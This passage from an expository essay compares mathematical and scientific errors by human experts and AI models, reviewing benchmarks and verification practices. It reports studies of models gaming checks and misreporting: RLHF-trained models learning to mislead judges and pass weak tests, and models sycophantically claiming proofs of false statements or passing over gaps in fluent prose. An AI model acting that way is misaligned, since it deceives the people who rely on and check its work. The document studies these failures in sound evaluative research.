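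People also go wrong at the hardest step. On the podcast, Tao recalls a problem about differential equations that he and four colleagues worked on for two months. They believed they had solved it, but while they were writing up the proof, one of them noticed that an expansion had 13 terms and their notes dealt with only 12. The missing term was worse than the other 12 put together, and they needed two years and a different approach to finish. A referee who found such a gap in an AI proof might well have called it typical of AI. The difference is that Tao's team found the gap before anyone else had to read the proof.

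First Proof cannot show how often human authors would leave such gaps, because the referees graded only AI submissions. The human solutions had gone through a separate review, and their authors had revised some of them. Mixing unrevised human proofs with the AI submissions would have allowed a direct comparison, though the referees would probably have guessed the origin of many. They described one submission as nearly what a mathematician would write, and another as containing phrases that no mathematician would use.

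*IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, also lacks comparable figures for human experts. The mathematicians who contributed the problems classified the errors in the models' answers. They marked logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions, in 40 per cent of the responses from Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Every other kind of error stayed well below 20 per cent.

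*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) comes closer, because it compares proofs by Claude Opus with human proofs of the same propositions. An AI judge and a further audit flagged 29 of the AI proofs as wrong, and two mathematically trained members of the team confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the model had proved exactly the given statement, but the human proof covered an additional case, and the judge mistook the omission of that case for an error. So a judge can mistake what the question was even when comparing proofs side by side. Because the human proofs served as the standard, the study could find errors only in the AI proofs.

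### Whether independent attempts make the same mistake

Two experts working separately often make different mistakes, so a second opinion is useful. If AI systems tend to make the same mistakes as each other, a second model adds less than a second person would.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how strongly different models' forecasting errors correlate. GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and versions of Claude and Gemini each gave probabilities for 568 questions about events. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation between models barely changed when the analysis left out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

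Suppose three forecasters make errors of the same typical size, too high as often as too low, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The mean squared error of their average forecast is then (1 + 2*r*)/3 times that of one forecaster. With *r* = 0.2, as for people, averaging reduces it to 47 per cent of one forecaster's. With *r* = 0.77, as for models, it falls only to 85 per cent, so consulting three models is not much better than consulting one.

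The human range, however, comes from earlier research, not from people who answered the same 568 questions. The choice of questions affects the correlation, because when something very unlikely happens, everybody's forecast is wrong in the same direction. The gap between 0.77 and 0.3 is wide enough that some of it is probably real, but only a test on shared questions could show how much.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong option. They agreed more often if they came from the same developer or had the same underlying design. Accurate models also agreed more often than inaccurate ones, so models may be converging on the same errors as they improve. The paper cautions that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others. Such an option would also tempt a well-informed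 person.

Neither study concerns mismatches. The First Proof reports include a few cases, but the evidence from them is mixed. On problem 3, in discrete probability, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT both based their proofs on two closely similar lemmas, which they credited to papers that do not appear to contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the harness's lemmas. Both systems ran on GPT-5.5 Pro, so this looks like the same mistake made twice. ProofCouncil also relied mainly on that model, but it avoided both lemmas and its proof passed.

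On problem 4, the same three systems failed differently. ProofCouncil gave a partial solution and labeled it as partial, the UCLA harness proved the weaker theorem, and ChatGPT invented the theorem it needed. In the February trial, only one of the two versions of Aletheia misread the fifth problem. Running a system twice would therefore reveal some misreadings, because the answers would address different questions. A second run would not help if the written problem lacked a condition, as with problem 75, where neither of two models restored the missing condition.

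A person and a model can also make the same mistake. Geoffrey Irving, commenting on a blog post in September 2025, described getting partway through a calculation before noticing a fundamental error. He gave GPT-5 the same question, and it made "the identical conceptual error" and reached the same wrong result. When he pointed out the error, it solved the problem correctly. This is one anecdote, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that no human would make the errors models make.

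### How authors respond when someone objects

Irving was commenting on *The QMA Singularity*, in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes getting help from GPT-5 with a paper on quantum computing. Aaronson and his co-author, Freek Witteveen, were studying a matrix that depends on a parameter θ and is characterized by numbers called eigenvalues, written λ₁(θ), λ₂(θ) and so on. They needed to show that the largest eigenvalue could not start near 0 and then spend a long time extremely close to 1.

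After five minutes, GPT-5 gave a confident, plausible answer that Aaronson could tell was wrong. He explained how he knew, and it produced something better. After a few rounds, and within half an hour, it suggested summing 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ)) over all the eigenvalues. This sum becomes very large when any eigenvalue gets close to 1. It is also a ratio of polynomials whose degree one can control, which limits its behavior in the way the proof required. Aaronson compared the exchange to working with "a grad student or colleague".

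Aaronson does not say what was wrong with the failed attempts, so the resemblance is in the conversation and may not extend to the errors. Several readers pointed out that the function is standard in neighbouring fields, and one of them, Phillip Harris, proposed a simpler one that Aaronson thought would work better. GPT-5 may have recalled the idea from its training data, as a well-read colleague might have from a paper. The question was also precise, and Aaronson could check each suggestion quickly. With a vaguer question, he might have had to work out which question the model was answering before he could tell whether it was wrong.

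Others had less luck. Sam Hopkins wrote under the same post that his exchanges with chatbots tended to go wrong and end in arguments with hidden errors that took a long time to find. He had only limited success using a second chatbot as a reviewer. A few months earlier, Tao had said on the podcast that when he tried to guide a model to a proof he already knew, it kept returning to the tool it had used before. He compared this to herding cats and found it more tiring than working alone.

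Models seem able to correct an error once someone has found it. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, the team told the model what had gone wrong in each of the 26 faulty proofs, without showing it the human proof, and it then produced a correct proof every time. A competent human author would presumably repair most such errors too. But a model may accept objections too readily, as the models that reviewed Hsu's paper for Oppenheim perhaps did. People often defend a result for too long, but none of these studies put the same objections to both models and people.

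Schneier and Sanders also expected people, unlike models, to admit when they do not know. The models fit that description in February, when, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten First Proof problems, of which two held up. By June, five of the rejected submissions included an admission that they were incomplete. Three of the five came from Momus, though, and its developers say a fault made the surrounding software insert disclaimers into some outputs, so those admissions may not have come from the model.

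In its third round, in October, First Proof (2026) gave negative marks for wrong answers to reward restraint. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, all built on newer models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got 9 of 10 answers correct, GPT-6 Astra got 7, a harness called MerLean got 4, and Humanize, which used an open-weight model, got none. Anthropic's Siege, running on Claude Opus 5.5, withheld five answers and got three of the other five right.

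AI systems can therefore decline to answer, at least if their designers give them a reason to. It is less clear whether Siege withheld the right answers. It got three out of five right, which is no better than Astra's seven out of ten, although Astra answered everything, and nobody knows how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. A system that has misread a question may also answer anyway, because its answer is right for the question as it read it.

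### Which differences anyone has measured

Two of these comparisons, one on translating statements into a formal language and one on forecasts, have numbers for both people and models, but in each the two groups worked on different material. For proofs, the best-supported difference is in the signals around an error, because the First Proof referees and Tao describe the same smooth treatment of difficult steps in AI proofs. People also make mismatches, and the evidence does not establish that theirs differ in kind from those of models. A badly stated question seems to produce them in both.

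| Feature | Human experts | AI systems | Status of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error sits | Often in the hardest step, or in a condition or purpose that nobody stated | Often in the same places, but sometimes in a step that no expert would get wrong | Reported by experts; nobody has counted both |
| Signals in the text | Traces of struggle near the difficult steps | Routine steps in detail, hard steps passed over in equally fluent prose | Reported by experts |
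| Reaction to an easy solution of an open problem | Suspicion that the statement is faulty | Often none | Conjectured; no human control group |
| Admission of ignorance | Common | Rare in early 2026; one system withheld half its answers in October | Conjectured; measured only for AI |
| Repetition across independent attempts | Forecast errors correlate at about 0.1 to 0.3 | Forecast errors correlate at about 0.77 | Measured for forecasts, on different questions; conjectured for mismatches |
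| Response to a challenge | Repair, or sometimes a long defence | Quick agreement, and usually repair once someone has identified the error | Reported by experts; no direct comparison |

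## Experiments on whether people and models notice a wrong answer

The cases so far include only errors that someone eventually found, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed. To measure that, experimenters give readers material with known faults, which either the experimenters planted or the authors later admitted, and count how many the readers report. Nearly all of these experiments use false statements, bad steps or wrong answers, and very few include anything like an answer to a different question.

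### People judging a model's answers

Developers often train chatbots with human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, this training rewards both.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether that happens, using two small models on two tasks. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program. Thirty-five experienced readers hired online judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts, and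 nobody told them whether an output came from before or after the training.

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the judges accepted many more of their wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings collected for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings from chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
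| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students judging the programs did not become careless, and even spent slightly longer on those written after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). But they relied heavily on running a few simple tests of their own, and the training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Some faulty programs then passed every test that a student wrote. The DNA test for living bacteria passes its two controls in much the same way.

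These were wrong answers, and Wen and colleagues did not label any of them as mismatches. The experiment supports the claim that training on human approval can make a model better at passing casual checks. It cannot show how often a specialist with a week to check would accept a sound answer to the wrong question. The models were also very small by current standards, and a version trained on correctness misled people far less often.

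Specialists with more time miss errors too. In a 2008 study, 607 peer reviewers read three papers about clinical trials without knowing that the experimenters had planted methodological flaws in them, such as a faulty method of randomly assigning patients. The reviewers found 27 per cent of the flaws. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave the same test to 15 language models. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96 per cent, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94 per cent, and the weakest model found more than half.

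The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody had asked them for a complete list of flaws, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. The models could also draw on newer guidelines on how to run trials. The old papers and their flaws may have been in the training data, though the models did at least as well on 58 trials published in 2026.

A faulty random assignment comes close to causing a mismatch, as in the pneumonia example. But random assignment is one of the first things a trained reviewer checks in a trial, so finding that flaw doesn't require working out an unstated purpose.

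Experiments like these also depend on the experimenters knowing the right answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-examine answers that physics benchmarks had marked as wrong. In 63 per cent of the error cases they audited, the benchmark was at fault. So a reader who seems to have accepted a wrong answer may be right.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer finds errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer reports, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real. A reviewer who flags every line has perfect recall but very low precision. Reporting a single glaring error gives a reviewer perfect precision, even if they missed every other error.

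Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested ten models on SPOT, a collection of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1 per cent and a precision of 6.1 per cent. It therefore found about 19 of the 91 errors in one pass through the papers. At that precision, it would have made about 315 reports, with about 15 that matched no known error for every one that did.

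Some of those alarms may have pointed to real errors that no author had acknowledged. Son and colleagues consider this highly unlikely, but an incomplete list of errors can only make precision look too low. In the study of 60 published AI papers, experts examined a later AI checker's reports one by one and found that its precision was 83 per cent.

Newer systems find many more of the errors in SPOT. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, ran tests on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 per cent of them. Google's tool, PAT, found 89.7 per cent. It splits a paper into sections, checks each with a separate agent and merges the reports.

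Comparing these figures with o3's 21.1 per cent exaggerates the progress. More than a quarter of the errors in SPOT are duplicated or manipulated images. In four attempts, o3 found none of those, but it found 62.6 per cent of the errors in equations and proofs. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, and they warn against a direct comparison.

They report no precision for PAT. The nearest evidence comes from a survey of authors who tried an earlier version on their own papers before submitting them to two computer science conferences. Of those who answered, 55.8 per cent at one conference and 64.8 per cent at the other considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. More than 90 per cent still found it helpful. An author can quickly dismiss a false alarm about their own paper, but an outside reader may need hours to do so.

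### Planted errors in recent papers

Documented errors are scarce, and a model may have seen the corrections in its training data, so many experimenters plant new errors. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, put one methodological or statistical flaw into each of 200 articles published in 2026 by journals including Nature, Science and Cell. Four current models found between 17.0 and 60.5 per cent of the flaws.

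Hamroun also had the models review the original articles. They recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. One model did so every time, so its recommendation can't help distinguish flawed papers from sound ones. A request for major revision isn't necessarily a false alarm, though, because sound papers often get one and published articles can contain mistakes.

A model can easily raise its recall by reporting more issues. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tests models on 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues, or about 3.6 per paper. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported between 2 and 7. Even if Astra had found every known issue, at least 11 of its 15 reports per paper would have matched none of them. Some of these extra reports may be real issues, because the list of known issues is deliberately incomplete, but the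 scoring ignores them whether or not they are correct.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers. It concludes that recall can now be measured but precision cannot, because experts would have to check every report by hand. It also cites a similar test at the University of Chicago in which the best configuration found 71.6 per cent of the planted errors. Nobody knows whether planted errors resemble the ones researchers make, and some may not be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reviewed a sample of 40 of its own planted errors and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not to be errors.

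In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared the overall quality of reviews, which avoids the problem of defining an error. They found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But this doesn't test whether a review found a known error, and a thorough and helpful review could still miss that the paper answers the wrong question.

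### How close these tests come to a mismatch

SPOT's six error categories cover derivations, images, inconsistent data, statistics, mislabelled materials and the setup of experiments, but none is for mismatches. An inappropriate statistical test might answer the wrong question, but the statistical category has only four errors. Son and colleagues also kept only errors that a reader could identify from the paper itself, which would exclude a case like Erdős problem 75, whose missing condition appears in other papers. A high score on SPOT is a reason to trust a model to find a bad step, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would notice a mismatch.

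*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) proposes planting a subtler error in physics papers. Each paper would apply a formula outside the conditions in which it holds, but the algebra would remain consistent. A reviewer checking line by line would miss this, much as the AI verifiers missed the problem with Hsu's condition. Scoring such a test requires care, because an automatic scorer would count a real error that nobody planted as a false alarm.

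There is a test of the gap between the literal and the intended statement, though it covers only half the problem. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on Proofs and Prompts, reports the results of an AI search for counterexamples to claims in mathematics preprints. In 27.9 per cent of 656 papers from before August 2026, the search found only what the post calls an "edge" case, where a claim fails as written but the author's intention is clear. Another 5.95 per cent had a central claim that needed reworking.

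So models can find places where a statement's literal meaning is stronger than the author intended. But a counterexample exists only if the literal statement is false. In problems 75 and 124, the literal statement was true and easier than the intended one, so a search for counterexamples would have found none.

### Asking models to prove false statements

A model can also fail by accepting a false premise in a question. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that each asked for a proof of something false. One problem originally asked for all functions with a certain property. The only such function is the one that always equals zero, but the altered version asks for a proof that another exists.

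GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still claimed to prove 29.0 per cent of the false statements, compared with 70.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user "sycophancy". On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5 per cent of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.7 per cent when it could not.

Deference to the user can't be the whole explanation. Petrov and colleagues also edited conversations so that the false theorem seemed to come from the model itself, and the failure rate rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. In another trial, a model wrote four responses to each problem and then chose the one it judged best. It often chose a "proof" of the false statement even though another response had avoided the mistake. A research agent that checks its own ideas could fail in the same way.

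BrokenMath counts one kind of answer as a success that is close to a mismatch, although the benchmark's false statements are not mismatches themselves. Petrov and colleagues call a response "corrected" if the model proves the original, true theorem without mentioning that the user asked for something else, though they would prefer the model to point out the change. A silent correction may be what the user wanted, but it may also leave the user believing that the model has proved the false statement. Such answers were rare for most models, but became more common when the prompt told the model to check the problem first. That instruction cut DeepSeek-V3.1's failures by 34.1 percentage points, and most of the gains in this experiment came from silent corrections.

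Results for models from 2026 come from a harder test, BrokenArXiv, which uses 87 false versions of statements from new research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives the share of cases in which each model either recognized the falsehood or admitted that it had no proof:

| Model | Did not claim a proof |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% |

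GPT-5.5 therefore still failed 28.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5 failed at almost the same rate on BrokenMath, which uses competition problems instead of research statements. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 shows how quickly such figures go out of date.

Accepting a false premise and accepting a bad proof seem to be separate weaknesses. *Beyond Benchmarks* also compares human and model grades for proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. After human review, Claude Opus 4.6's proofs earned 47.0 per cent of the points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had given them 66.1 per cent, Opus 4.6 itself 58.9 per cent, and GPT-5.4 the same grade as the human reviewers. Yet GPT-5.4 failed on most of the false research statements. The competition had only six problems, and the models graded the proofs first, which may have influenced the human grades.

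### Separating judgment from agreement

BrokenMath and BrokenArXiv contain only false statements, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) show how misleading such a score can be. They trained a small model to judge whether mathematical statements were true, then tested it on 200 true statements and 200 false ones made by altering the true ones as little as possible. Their measure, the discrimination gap, is the share of false statements a model calls false minus the share of true statements it calls false.

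Before training, the model rejected 38.0 per cent of the false statements and 38.5 per cent of the true ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them. After training, it rejected 79.0 per cent of the false statements and 51.5 per cent of the true ones, a gap of 27.5 points. The same training appeared to improve the model by 46.5 points on part of BrokenArXiv, where there were no true statements and so no way to measure how many more of them the model wrongly rejected.

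Even a real improvement can leave a reviewer with many false alarms. If 5 of every 100 statements in a set of papers were false, the trained model would flag about 4 of those and 49 of the 95 true ones, or roughly 12 false alarms for each error it caught.

The same control works for objections. To find out whether GPT-5.1 followed Oppenheim's argument against Hsu's condition or merely agreed with him, one could give one copy of the model a sound objection and another copy a nearly identical but unsound one. The sound objection is that the condition rejects H₂, the linear Hamiltonian that couples distant points, and so cannot be a test of nonlinearity. The unsound one replaces H₂ with H₁, the local linear Hamiltonian, which the condition accepts. A model that works through the mathematics will agree with the first objection and reject the second.

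A model could judge a single pair correctly by luck, so the test needs many papers. Both objections in a pair should sound equally confident. Suppose a model accepts 95 per cent of the sound objections and 90 per cent of the unsound ones. If the two kinds are equally common, an accepted objection has a 51 per cent chance of being sound, compared with 50 per cent before the model judged it.

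## Verification practices and what each one catches

To find a mismatch, a reviewer needs a statement of the question that does not come from the answer. Most of the practices in this table are ways to get one. They appear in roughly the order a reviewer would use them.

| Practice | What it catches | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the answer, write down what would count as one | A result that has drifted to a narrower or easier question | Minutes | Conditions that the reader also takes for granted |
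| Show someone only the result, ask which question it settles, and compare | A result that the surrounding text oversells | Half an hour of a colleague's time | A fault in the original question |
| If an open problem turns out to be easy, recheck its statement | Missing conditions and wrong definitions | Minutes to become suspicious, sometimes days to find the fault | A misstated problem that is still hard |
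| Look up the main known obstacle and see how the result overcomes it | A result that avoids the difficulty by changing the question | Hours of reading | Subjects where nobody has identified an obstacle |
| Try a new test or method on known-answer cases | A test that detects a neighbouring property | Hours if the cases exist, months if someone has to create them | A neighbour that nobody thought of |
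| Ask the person who posed the problem | Unstated purposes and conventions | An email | An asker who is dead, vague or mistaken |
| Record which steps came from the model | Choices that nobody reviewed because everyone assumed an expert had made them | Bookkeeping throughout the project | Ideas that people and the model developed together |

If the person who posed the problem is easy to reach, it makes sense to ask them first, because one reply may make several other steps unnecessary. The record has to be kept from the start of the work.

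The person restating the question should see the theorem, formula or main table, but not the title, abstract or introduction, which usually state the question the author meant to answer. They do not need to follow the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript that "the paper is not written for humans", according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But its main theorem fits in one sentence, which includes the external force.

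### Choosing known-answer cases

A test meant to detect one property may detect a neighbouring property instead. Checking the test on cases with known answers can reveal this error only if some of those cases have exactly one of the two properties. A test for the neighbouring property gives the right verdict on every case that has both properties or neither, so adding more cases of those kinds will not reveal the problem.

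For the test for living bacteria, one such case is water full of dead bacteria, which contains the DNA but no living bacteria. For Hsu's condition, one is a linear Hamiltonian that couples distant points, because the neighbouring property was action at a distance.

Hsu tested Weinberg's local term, which has only the intended property, but kept the condition even though the term passed. A reviewer can guard against this by writing down, before running the test, which result on which case would make them abandon it. A colleague who sees only the result and writes down the question it answers can also help, because that question may name the neighbouring property.

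### An invented example: counting frogs by their calls

The manager of a nature reserve wants to know whether its frog population is declining. She gives a research agent six years of spring recordings from 40 ponds. The agent reports that calls per minute have fallen by 30 per cent and concludes that the population is shrinking. Its code runs, and the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The manager asks an ecologist to check the report.

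Before opening the AI's proposal, the ecologist writes that an answer must give the trend in the number of adult frogs, and that a trend in anything else counts only if it follows that number. She then shows a colleague the graph and its formula, without explanation, and he writes down the question they seem to answer: "Are the frogs in these ponds calling less than they used to?" This differs from the manager's question, though both would have the same answer if each frog called equally often every year.

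She is more suspicious because the method is so easy. Her colleagues have tried for years to count frogs by ear, and this formula is one line long. She looks up what has stopped them and finds that frogs call less on cold nights and that females hardly call at all.

One pond provides known-answer cases, because a student marked every adult frog there before and after a disease killed half of them:

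| Comparison | Number of frogs | Calls per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the disease, both nights warm | 80, then 40 | 24, then 12 |
| Two warm nights in the same week | 80, then 80 | 24, then 24 |
| A warm night and a cold night in the same week | 80, then 80 | 24, then 9 |
| A cold night before the disease and a warm night after it | 80, then 40 | 9, then 12 |

The formula gives the right result in the first two rows. In the third it indicates a decline that did not happen, and in the fourth it indicates an increase although half the frogs have died. The ecologist then finds that the reserve's staff have been starting their recordings earlier each spring, when the nights are colder. When she compares only nights of similar temperature, the 30 per cent drop disappears.

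The ecologist also asks the manager why she needs to know, which the recordings could not have shown. The manager is deciding whether to dig a new pond, which depends on the number of breeding females, so even a corrected count of calls would not be enough. The ecologist recommends counting clumps of eggs.

According to its log, the agent chose the call rate in its first few minutes, and no person reviewed the choice, although two people later checked the statistics. Its software for picking out frog calls works well, so the reserve can keep using it.

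### What would have exposed the earlier cases

With hindsight, it is fairly easy to match each earlier case to a practice:

- Trying Hsu's condition on a linear Hamiltonian that couples distant points would have shown that it rejects theories with no nonlinearity in them.
- Writing down which meaning of "convolution" or "completeness" counted would have exposed many of Aletheia's mismatches on the Erdős problems.
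- Asking specialists, since nobody could ask Erdős, did expose the missing condition in problem 75.
- The short proof of problem 124 was a reason to recheck the statement, and Buzzard called for that within an hour.
- OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents made no such error, but a colleague who saw only the theorem would have mentioned the force, which many readers of the news missed.
- Comparing the proposed detector for failing predictions with the written brief would have shown that it used nothing specific to prior-fitted networks.
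- Asking David Africa what the trait space was for would have revealed the purpose that the brief left out.
- Giving Kosmos's statistical test two large samples with almost the same shape would have shown that it calls them different.
- Scanning patients who have swelling but no scarring would show how far the T1 measurement can mislead someone who uses it in place of fibrosis.

### Whether to check the proof or the question first

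A team with many answers and few experts has to decide which check to do first. Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems provides some realistic numbers. Suppose the team has 200 answers, of which 63 are valid. Checking a proof takes 3 hours, checking whether an answer addresses the intended question takes 15 minutes, and neither check makes mistakes. Suppose also that misreadings are as common among the flawed answers as among the valid ones, at 50 in 63, or 79 per cent.

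Only the counts come from Feng and colleagues. The times are guesses. The last assumption is also a guess, because the study does not report how many of the flawed answers also misread the question.

| Order | First check | Second check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | 200 answers × 0.25 hours = 50 hours | 41.3 answers × 3 hours = 124 hours | 174 hours |
| Proof first | 200 answers × 3 hours = 600 hours | 63 answers × 0.25 hours = 16 hours | 616 hours |

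Checking the question first saves more than two thirds of the time. If that check takes *c* hours instead of 15 minutes, the two orders cost the same when

200*c* + 124 = 600 + 63*c*

which gives *c* ≈ 3.5 hours. The question check can therefore take slightly longer than the proof check and still be worth doing first, because it rejects a larger share of the answers (79 per cent, compared with 68.5 per cent).

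The result depends partly on how many of the flawed answers are assumed to misread the question. If none do, the first check removes only the 50 valid mismatches, and the team has to read 150 proofs. Checking the question first then takes 500 hours in total, which is still less than 616, but it stops saving time once each question check takes more than about 1.1 hours.

Fifteen minutes is probably too short for some problems. Working out what Erdős had meant was part of the longest step for Feng and colleagues, and problem 75 needed outside experts. Fifteen minutes is enough to notice that a proof is suspiciously short or that a term has two meanings, but not to compare three old papers.

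A team could therefore split the question check into a quick version before the proof check and a thorough version after it. Suppose the quick version catches 36 of every 50 misreadings, roughly what the non-specialists on Feng's team seem to have managed, and the thorough version takes 10 hours per answer and catches the rest. Quick checks on all 200 answers take 50 hours and leave about 86 answers. Checking the proofs of those takes 257 hours and leaves 27 valid answers, and thorough checks on these take 270 hours. The total is 577 hours, compared with 1,230 hours for checking every proof first and then giving all 63 valid answers the thorough check.

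### Which practices have evidence behind them

Rechecking the problem statement after an easy solution has the best record. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly find faulty statements this way. On the Erdős problems, 50 of Aletheia's 63 valid proofs did not answer the intended question. An experiment by Petrov and colleagues also gives some support, since DeepSeek-V3.1 claimed far fewer false proofs when instructed to check the problem first. But that check would not help with a problem like Erdős 124, which is true as written.

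Asking people who know the problem has also worked. Feng and colleagues write that the number of answers they considered meaningfully correct was "substantially higher" before their last round of checks on the literature and Erdős's intentions. The number fell again after they sent the solutions to outside experts. They did not compare this with other uses of the same time.

Some evidence also supports testing ideas on cases where the answer is already known. People who write formal definitions use such cases to catch mistakes, and Oppenheim's comparison of linear and nonlinear Hamiltonians exposed the problem with Hsu's condition. In both settings someone had to think of the right case, and nobody knows how often reviewers fail to do so.

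The other practices are sensible but have much less evidence behind them. Translating a Lean statement back into prose resembles asking a colleague to restate the question, and it can miss an unfamiliar definition. Looking up the main obstacle does not guarantee catching the error either, since Hsu cited Gisin's result. Writing down what would count as an answer is similar to registering a clinical trial's main outcome in advance, but registration commits the author rather than the reader.

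A trial of these practices could use answers that experts have already graded, such as Aletheia's 63 valid ones. One group of mathematicians would review them as usual, and another would first write down what would count as an answer to each question. Researchers would need to count both how many of the 50 answers to a different question each group caught and how many of the 13 good answers it rejected.

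### Records of what the model did

In their paper on Aletheia, Feng and colleagues propose a short record called a human-AI interaction card. It lists in order what people asked or did and what the model returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the paper that generalized problem 1051 begins with Erdős and Ronald Graham's 1980 statement of the problem and Aletheia's correct solution. People then proved a more general version and asked for an interesting further generalization. Gemini Deep Think proposed one with a non-rigorous argument, and people weakened its assumptions and proved it.

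Such a card shows the question as the model received it, so a reader can check for mismatches by comparing that wording with the theorem and the original source. A card for Hsu's article would have shown the referee that the test was GPT-5's idea.

Feng and colleagues also sort results into three levels: primarily human, collaborative and essentially autonomous. For the last two, they suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the model's essential ideas. Choosing a level can take some judgement. They call a result primarily human even if a conversation with a model led the mathematician to the main idea, as long as the model contributed no mathematics of its own.

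The mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of a paper as written by a person or by an AI, with links to the conversations. The Decoder points out that the labelling takes a lot of time, and that it can be unclear who deserves credit when one party writes the prompt and then selects and corrects the output. The labels also don't record who chose the question, which is the most useful fact for finding a mismatch between question and answer.

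Most authors provide much less. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) looked at all 152 papers that appeared in two areas of mathematics on the preprint server arXiv between 14 and 18 September 2026.

| Statement about AI in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
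| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

De Bie thinks the 34.9 per cent probably underestimates how many authors used AI for the mathematics. He wrote to every paper's authors and asked those without a statement to add one. By the time he published, he had received 33 replies, and several authors had promised to add one. Some refused to say which model they had used.

Disclosure rules are becoming stricter. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. Springer has told the editors of a journal De Bie works with that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

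A rule that requires only a statement of AI use may not help reviewers much, since Hsu's brief acknowledgement would probably satisfy it. De Bie asks for more detail, including which model the authors used, for which theorem or section, and whether they used it to explore ideas, write proofs or review them. He counted such statements but did not test whether they help anyone find errors.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of an October meeting of thirty-two mathematicians at Harvard, proposes a practice borrowed from laboratory science. Large groups of authors would specify who did what, with roles such as investigation, analysis, validation and writing. If the roles are unclear, all the authors should understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims. The report adds that neither formal proof nor AI checking replaces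 this responsibility. "Validation" could include checking that the theorem answers the intended question, but naming a person for that task would be safer.

### OpenAI's mathematics advisory group

OpenAI announced an advisory group on 21 September 2026, after many mathematicians had criticized how the company released the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI wants the group to review new results, help judge their significance, and advise on how to publish them and on academic standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*). The group will not advise OpenAI on how fast to pursue new mathematics.

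The group's own website, AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes its role slightly differently, as advising any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. One member, Hairer (2026), adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

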